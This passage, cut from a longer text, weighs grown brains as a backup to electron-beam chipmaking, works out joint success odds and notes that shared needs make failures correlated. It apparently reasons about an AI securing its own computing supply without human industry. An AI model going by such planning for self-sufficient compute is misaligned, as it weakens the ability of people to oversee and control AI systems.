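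That makes the brains a backup plan, which is worth having only if it might succeed where the main plan fails. If electron beams had a 60 per cent chance of working in time and grown brains a 10 per cent chance, and the two were independent, having both would raise the chance that at least one worked to 64 per cent. But both need power, robots, clean rooms and chips that last for decades, so they would tend to fail together and the gain would be smaller. Brains would help most if an AI turned out to be very good at biology but could not purify silicon or make the chemicals that chips require.
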